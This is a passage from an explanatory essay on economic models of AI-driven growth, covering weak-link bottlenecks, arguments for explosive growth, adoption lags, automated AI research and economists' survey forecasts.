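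They then combined these estimates with official productivity data. Productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster on tasks performed by machines than on tasks performed by humans. Most of the benefit came from using these fast-improving machines for more and more tasks. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of TFP growth since then would not have happened.

These figures depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation. If the true rate was half that, the advantage of machines could have been as small as 0.1 points a year. Jones and Tonetti describe the measurement as "heroic" and the numbers as preliminary.

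Their forecast adds a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, firms use the machines for more tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more research. They run the model with two rates of improvement:

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly advantage of machines over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
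| Early growth | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Income can't become infinite, so the equations stop describing a real economy before that point, perhaps because energy or land runs short.

Jones and Tonetti also modeled a case in which 3% of tasks always need people. Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at those tasks. But when machines improve at the slower rate, this economy takes about 75 years to diverge visibly from one that automates everything, so whether the last tasks can be automated makes little difference to forecasts until about 2100. At the faster rate, it matters within a few decades.

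The fast case also starts too high, with growth of 4.2% a year in 2020, far above what the United States has achieved since. It is better read as a description of what would happen once machines everywhere started to improve as fast as computers. If that began in 2030, the explosion would come around 2070. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford in May, Jones (2026) gives newer figures for the fast case, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, but these also start too high.

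These forecasts are well above some earlier ones. Acemoglu estimated a TFP gain of under 1% over ten years. Jones and Tonetti also cite a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 points a year, or about 7% in total. Both estimates cover a single decade and are of little use for predicting what happens if AI learns to do most of the remaining work.

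### Objections to the slow explosion

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little that is specific to AI, so it is unlikely to persuade people who expect AI to be different. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, companies would direct their research at the tasks causing the bottleneck, because those tasks would earn the most money.

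This objection is strong because Jones himself stresses that scarcity and high returns are found at the weak links. But a high return on automating a task doesn't guarantee that inventors will succeed. Child care has been expensive for decades, which gives them a strong reason to automate it, and people still do nearly all of it.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow through investment. Jones and Tonetti already let machines fully replace people at any task where machines are cheaper, so digital workers would change the forecast mainly if they reached the last human tasks sooner than other machines would. AI could also help people with the tasks it can't take over, Coey suggests. For example, a nurse with a good AI assistant might care for more patients, which would strengthen the weak link even though a person still did the work.

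The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) disagrees mainly about timing. It predicts that by about 2030 AI and robots will outperform people at every task that growth requires, and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. The remaining weak links would then be things like energy, and σ would no longer matter. The claim about σ is too strong, because a shortage of energy can limit output just as a shortage of nurses can. But companies can build power plants much faster than a country can raise and train more people.

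The prediction also requires firms to adopt general-purpose robots almost as soon as they work. Robots that could rewire a building in 2030 would still have to pass inspection, and manufacturers would have to build millions of them. So growth in 2040 could be lower than the post predicts even if it is right about what machines will be able to do in 2030.

### The economic case for explosive growth

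At present, an economy that reinvests its output gets more machines but not more people, so each additional machine adds less output. Erdil and Besiroglu consider what would happen if AI could replace people across nearly all tasks, which would let the economy build AI workers as well as machines. They give three reasons why growth might then become explosive.

First, research would speed up along with everything else. They use two equations:

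Y = A × K^β

growth of A is proportional to A^(−φ) × I^λ

A is productivity, K is everything that investment can build, including AI workers, and I is spending on research. The exponent β measures how much output rises when the economy builds more of everything, φ how much harder new ideas get to find, and λ how well research spending turns into ideas. Growth accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1

Research on American productivity suggests that λ/φ is about 0.32, so β has to exceed 0.68. This means that doubling all machines and AI workers would have to raise output by at least 60%, which should be easy to meet unless land, energy or tasks that only people can do become bottlenecks.

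Their second reason doesn't need any new ideas. If AI workers are cheap enough, the economy can simply build a great many of them. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth exceeds 30% if the cost of the computing equipment for one AI worker is below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, from the price of computer chips and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs. An economy would then need to save about 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate.

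At that price, $2.5 trillion of equipment could match the American labor force of 165 million people. This low price is why the calculation gives such high growth, but it is also the calculation's weakest assumption. It covers the computation for thinking but not a body for physical work. The amount of computation in a human brain is also very uncertain, and a tenfold higher cost would put the threshold out of reach.

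The third reason is that automating a large part of the economy within a few years would raise output quickly, even if growth slowed afterward. The last column of the first table shows this case, in which growth peaks at 30% when an 11-fold gain is adopted over ten years. This reason depends more directly on fast adoption than the other two.

A technical note from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, uses a simpler rule. If a dollar of machines produces q dollars of output a year, the economy invests a share s of output, and machines wear out at rate δ, the stock of machines grows at s × q − δ. With 20% investment and 5% wear, growth of 30% requires a dollar of machines to produce $1.75 a year. Korinek and colleagues put today's capital at about 3.5 times yearly output, which means a dollar of capital produces about 29 cents a year. So even if machines replace people, growth won't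 be explosive unless the machines are also far cheaper, relative to what they produce, than today's capital.

Both sides have some historical support. American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and computers, so another great invention might only keep growth from slowing. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a 2021 Coefficient Giving report by Tom Davidson, argues that growth has increased a great deal over the longer course of history, and that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another increase.

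Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against high confidence, partly because their models must predict conditions no economy has experienced. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) similarly describes their paper and Davidson's as useful thought experiments but limited in method.

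The weak-link forecasts and the case for explosive growth differ mainly on how soon AI will be able to do the last essential tasks, and whether it will ever do all of them. Jones and Tonetti also find explosive growth when machines improve fast enough and can do every task, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that bottlenecks could prevent it.

### Where firms' barriers enter the models

Most of these models leave out the barriers that firms describe. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper. No firm waits for a legal review, loses money on a failed project or lacks the staff to run the machine. But their slow case reflects past barriers indirectly, because they based it on how fast firms actually automated. Adding another adoption lag to that case risks counting the same delay twice.

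Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is more explicit about delays. It links investment in computing power to the share of tasks that AI can automate, then to output, and back to investment. Building chips or other capital faster costs more per unit, so the economy can't expand its stock of AI workers overnight. But a single imaginary planner makes all the decisions to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, so the model leaves out delays caused by reluctant managers or conflicting departments. An optional part of *GATE* makes investors uncertain whether more computing power will bring more automation, which can reduce their investment. This resembles the option value of waiting, but the uncertainty is about AI's progress rather than one firm's return from using it.

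| Model | What slows AI's effect | Treatment of firms' barriers | Delay or cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic arithmetic | An assumed speed of adoption | All combined in one number | Delays a fixed gain and lowers peak growth |
| Korinek and colleagues | An assumed path for the share of work done with AI | All combined in one path | Delays |
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks where people are still cheaper than machines | None directly, though the slow case reflects past ones | Delays, or caps if some tasks always need people |
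| *GATE* | Costs of building computing power and other capital quickly | None | Delays, though scarce land or resources can limit growth |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Time needed to build AI workers | None, apart from regulation as a separate objection | Slightly lowers growth |

None of these models explains how long a firm takes to reorganize or what would speed that up. The modelers either leave adoption out or choose its speed themselves. Their growth forecasts, whether 15% or much lower, are therefore no evidence of how quickly firms will adopt AI.

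A lag can also do more than postpone growth if it slows the reinvestment that growth depends on. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years between investing in AI workers and having them at work reduce predicted growth only slightly. The effect is larger in a very simple version of the loop, in which growth g satisfies

g × (1 + g × T) = g₀

Here g₀ is growth without any delay and T is the average delay in years. If g₀ is 30%, an average delay of one year reduces growth to 24%, two years to 21%, and ten years to 13%. The reduction lasts as long as the delay does, because each round of investment has to wait for the output of the last.

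Whether firms' barriers to adopting AI delay explosive growth depends on which firms face them. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI delays its own gains, but a chip factory, power company or mining firm that adopts it slowly also delays the construction of more AI workers. Explosive growth could therefore begin while most of the economy is still adopting AI slowly, if the industries that build and power AI adopt it much faster.

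## What adoption lags do to AI timelines

A capability timeline gives the date when AI will be able to do certain work, and an impact timeline gives the date when that ability will change output or employment. The adoption lag is the time between the two dates. If an AI that can do any office job appears in 2030 and firms take ten years to adopt it widely, the impact comes in 2040. If they take twenty years, the impact comes in 2050, but the AI still appears in 2030.

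Amodei forecast the two dates separately in his early 2026 interview with Patel. His "country of geniuses in a data center" would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and use a computer as an office worker does. His hunch, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing", was that it would exist within one to three years, and he was 90% sure of it within ten. He was less certain how long AI companies would then take to reach trillions of dollars in revenue. He said it could take one or two years, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long.

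| Capable AI exists by | Impact after a 1-year lag | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | 2028 | 2032 | 2047 |
| Early 2029 | 2030 | 2034 | 2049 |
| Early 2036 | 2037 | 2041 | 2056 |

Amodei's range for the lag spans four years and his range for capability spans nine, so on his assumptions the date of the impact depends mostly on AI research. The last column is closer to the normal technology view. For someone who thinks the lag could be anywhere from one to twenty years, the date depends mostly on how quickly firms adopt AI.

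Even Amodei expects some effects to take much longer than others. In medicine, which he regards as the hardest case, an AI might discover cures for most diseases, but companies would still have to make the drugs and get them approved. He noted that Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and that polio survives in remote places decades after the first vaccine.

The lag also depends on when capable AI arrives, because firms change in the meantime. Suppose the wholesaler will replace its old stock system in 2029 whatever happens. If a drop-in worker becomes available in 2027, the firm waits two years to use it. If it becomes available in 2030, the firm can start at once. Getting the capability three years earlier therefore brings the impact forward by only one year. Some waits, such as a legal review of the finished product, can't start until the AI exists, so they don't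 shrink when it arrives later.

### AI research as a way around slow firms

A few companies do most of the leading AI research, and they can use their own models immediately, before customers have access. Much of their engineers' work is code that the models can read. Amodei said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write code themselves. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, AI capabilities could accelerate while most of the economy changes slowly.

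In early 2026, Amodei estimated Anthropic's speed-up at 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. He expected it to keep growing as the company removed the remaining obstacles, and METR's later estimate of a doubled pace suggests that it did.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. This could compress years of advances into months or less, and capabilities could then grow much faster than society can adapt. *AI 2027* relies on the same feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. If that happens, the gap between what AI can do and what firms do with it would widen, at least for a time.

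In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out the conditions for such a loop to produce explosive growth. In their model, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research, but new ideas get harder to find. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh this difficulty.

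Erdil and Besiroglu's research equation, applied to software alone, shows where customers matter. Let S be the quality of AI software and R the amount of research effort:

growth of S is proportional to R^λ × S^(−φ)

As before, λ measures how well effort pays off and φ how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, R rises in step with S. If better AI also earns revenue that pays for more computing power, R rises faster, in proportion to S^(1 + e), where e is the strength of that effect. Progress accelerates if

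λ × (1 + e) > φ

The table sets λ at 0.6 and assumes that the first doubling of S takes a year.

| Case | φ | e | Time for the sixth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder slowly, no extra revenue | 0.5 | 0 | 8.5 months |
| Ideas get harder quickly, no extra revenue | 0.8 | 0 | 24 months |
| Ideas get harder quickly, extra revenue buys computing power | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8.5 months |

In the first case, AI companies could accelerate progress without help from the rest of the economy. In the other two, progress accelerates only if customers pay for more computing power, so slow adoption could prevent it. Research on overall American productivity puts λ at about a third of φ, far below the level needed for acceleration without customers. But the ratio may be quite different for software research, because AI companies can run software experiments quickly and cheaply.

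Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, their model reaches a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. Since 5% is so little, slow adoption in those sectors might not prevent the acceleration. They find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, but much of the dispute is about how fast it will advance.

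Their earlier slides, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), quote a bolder version of the argument. In this version, regulation or social choices could easily slow the rollout of AI in medicine and law, but automating AI research would still be enough for a growth explosion because automated engineers could then solve all the remaining bottlenecks. This is plausible for robotics, which is an engineering problem. But better engineering can't give an AI a license to practice medicine, so the argument works better for the capability timeline than for the impact timeline. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues themselves say that a tremendous boost to the wider economy depends on AI being deployed throughout it.

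### Google's two accounts of its progress

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has made apparently conflicting statements about whether this loop has started. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was taking over parts of the work, but people remained involved.

According to Decrypt's article on the report, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The Argon model scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

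The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). In a Taiwanese report on the same interview, *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), he makes the weaker claim that recent gains and faster releases are related to progress in self-improvement. He also said that Google would not completely withdraw human oversight.

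Kavukcuoglu could be right to call AI a major factor even if the October report is right that there has been no acceleration. In the second case in the table, progress slows even though AI does all the research, because ideas get harder to find so quickly. If AI's help is just enough to offset that difficulty, progress stays on its old trend.

Google's research may also have sped up between the two statements, but the several new models it released that autumn are weak evidence of this, because a company can divide the same progress among more models. The October finding deserves more weight than the interview because it rests on an assessment of the whole research process, whereas an interview is partly a chance to impress customers and investors. Together with METR's estimate for Anthropic, this evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research much more at some companies than at others.

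### What AI research needs from the rest of the economy

AI companies can adopt their own models quickly, but they depend on other firms for money, chips and possibly experience. Through any of these, slow adoption by other firms could also delay advances in AI capabilities.

Amodei said that a data center takes a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to order computing power long before it knows how much customers will pay. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If it kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing a year and earned only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. Amodei therefore planned for revenue in the hundreds of billions. Uncertainty about adoption led Anthropic to buy less computing power, even though he thought the technology itself was only a year or two away.

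The delay from adoption lags could be modest. If Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027 instead of $1 trillion, and it would reach $1 trillion about ten months later. A much longer delay would require revenue growth to collapse, and as of the end of October 2026 Anthropic's revenue was still close to the tenfold path.

AI companies also don't need most firms to become customers. Software companies, banks and a few other heavy users might provide $1 trillion in revenue, which would be only about 2% of world wages. Large technology companies can pay for AI from their other businesses for a while. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested $448 billion in 2025, far more than AI was earning. If customers didn't follow, investors could lose patience, and research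 would then slow sharply.

Expanding the supply of chips and electricity takes longer than improving software. Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey pointed out that power plants, data centers and robotic factories take years to build. AI companies can improve their software on the chips they already have, but they also need computing power to test new ideas. How far they can get without more chips is uncertain, and it matters a great deal for the first case in the table.

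Experience of work is harder to buy. Amodei recalled that GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other text. Models began to generalize well only after developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet. The internet contains very little about how a particular wholesaler keeps its suppliers happy or how a nurse runs a ward. If AI needs similarly broad experience of work, AI companies may have to get it from customers, and cautious customers would slow them down. Developers of self-driving cars had this problem for two decades.

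Amodei doesn't think AI companies need to train models on every job. They train models on a wide range of tasks so that the models generalize to others, and he says skills already carry over from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. He is still unsure about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Patel replied that programming may be a special case because so much of its context is written down.

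If Patel is right, slow adoption would delay some capabilities much more than others. AI companies have plenty of experience with AI research, so a lack of customers should do little to stop a model from learning to do it. A lack of customers could do much more to delay an AI that can run a hospital ward. The feedback loop in AI research could then start early but take longer to produce an AI that can do any job.

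### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

Karger and colleagues asked separately for forecasts of AI's capabilities and of its economic effects. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), and 401 members of the public.

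Only about 3% of the economists and AI experts Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to compensate, but only two of the 69 came from their list of famous economists. The results are informed opinions and may not represent the whole profession.

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030:

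- In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that would take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
- In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents. Robots can help in any home or factory.

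According to the instructions, the scenarios described what AI would be capable of, and regulation, social norms or integration problems could still delay its use. A respondent could therefore expect both rapid AI progress and slow economic change without contradiction.

On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. The next table compares all four groups.

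| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Expected US growth in 2045–49 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the rapid scenario, the economists' forecasts imply an American economy 25% larger in 2050 than their main forecasts do. They were very unsure, and the median economist gave an 80% range of 1.0% to 7.0% for annual growth in the late 2040s. No group's median growth forecast was close to 30%, although some AI experts expected growth well above 10%.

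Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption to explain why such capable AI would add so little growth. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, whose gains took decades to appear. Many also mentioned aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

Adoption lags alone can't explain these forecasts. The economists expected growth of 3.3% a year in 2025–29 if progress was rapid, and only 3.5% two decades later. If slow adoption were only delaying a huge gain, growth should be much faster by the late 2040s, unless firms took even longer to adopt AI.

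The economists' forecasts of AI use support the same conclusion. Generative AI assisted with roughly 3% of American work hours in 2024. In the rapid scenario, economists expected that share to reach 24% by 2030 and 62% by 2050, yet they still predicted growth of 3.5%. They must believe that something besides slow adoption limits the gain, such as weak links. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the economists may also have stayed too close to the historical figures, which the survey displayed prominently.

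### What the experts disagree about

Karger and colleagues tested whether economists disagree mainly about AI or about its economic effects. Cunningham (2025) had concluded that the main disagreement was about how fast capabilities would improve. Karger and colleagues asked each economist for low, middle and high growth forecasts, both overall and for the rapid scenario. They then fitted a bell curve to each economist's answers, combined the curves, and divided the total variance into four parts.

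| Source of variation in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.3% |

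Most of the variation comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. About 98% of the variation that comes from disagreement between economists concerns what happens to growth once AI reaches a given level. Two economists who agreed on when AI could do office work could still disagree widely about its effect on GDP.

The last row is so small partly because these economists expect AI progress to have little effect on growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But they expect growth to be only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others, so moving from 6.7% to 20% changes expected growth by 0.13 points. If they expected 30% growth in the rapid scenario, the same move would change expected growth by 3.7 points. Disagreement about AI progress could therefore matter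 much more for the growth forecasts of people who take explosive growth seriously.

The decomposition also can't show how much of the disagreement is about adoption. "Growth within a scenario" depends on how fast firms adopt AI, but also on weak links, new jobs for displaced workers and government policy. Economists may also have pictured the same scenario differently. In the rapid scenario, one might have imagined excellent software and clumsy robots, while another might have imagined both at their best. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect because the written explanations mostly showed a similar understanding of the scenarios.

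Other evidence from the study supports the main result. In February 2026, members of a separate expert panel considered the rapid scenario more likely than the survey's respondents had, but made much the same economic forecasts. People can evidently expect AI capabilities to advance much sooner without expecting the economic impact to come any sooner.

### The record of recent forecasts

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions in October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Based on that record, Amodei's dates may be a little early, and the superforecasters' 13% chance of rapid progress is probably too low.

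Todd's examples include both capability and adoption, and two of them can be set beside American firms' own forecast of their AI use.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September |
| Sales: combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
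| Adoption: share of American firms using AI | About 22% by the fall of 2026 (firms themselves) | 24.6% in early October |

Forecasters underestimated all three, but the largest error was on capability, even though Todd was more optimistic than most. The errors aren't strictly comparable, because different people made the forecasts at different times, and AI has advanced unusually fast in mathematics. Still, we would expect this pattern if capability were advancing faster than adoption.

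AI revenue depends on both adoption and capability. It rises when firms use AI more, but also when a better model attracts customers who had no use for the last one. The superforecasters may have expected firms to buy AI more slowly than they did, or they may have expected worse products, and we can't tell which from their revenue forecast. The firms' own forecast is a better test of adoption, and it was off by less than three percentage points. But it counts any use of AI, so we can't tell from it whether forecasters also misjudged how extensively firms would use it.

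The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey probably underestimated capability too. They gave a 39% chance that AI in 2030 would best match the slow scenario, in which it can do half of one-day freelance programming jobs. METR's 50% time horizon for software reached about twelve hours in early 2026, before or soon after the survey closed. METR's tasks are tidier than real jobs, and the scenarios also cover robots, which have further to go. Even so, AI seems to have reached roughly the slow scenario's level in programming about four years early.

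Correcting that mistake would hardly change the economists' growth forecast. For 2025–29, they expected growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. The average, weighted by the probability of each scenario, is 2.5%. If the chance of rapid progress were 50% instead of 14%, the average would rise to 2.8%. So if the forecasts within each scenario were sound, a forecaster could badly misjudge AI progress and still predict growth almost correctly.

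Todd's scores don't test those forecasts, because eighteen months is too short to observe growth over five or twenty years. The economists' forecasts of work hours will be easier to check. They expected generative AI to assist with about 10% of American work hours in 2030, or 24% if progress was rapid. Based on workers' reports, the share was around 4.5% in the winter of 2025–26. If it passes 24% well before 2030, economists will have underestimated adoption as well as capability. If it is still near 10% in 2030 although AI can do most office work, they will have underestimated capability but correctly predicted the lag in adoption.
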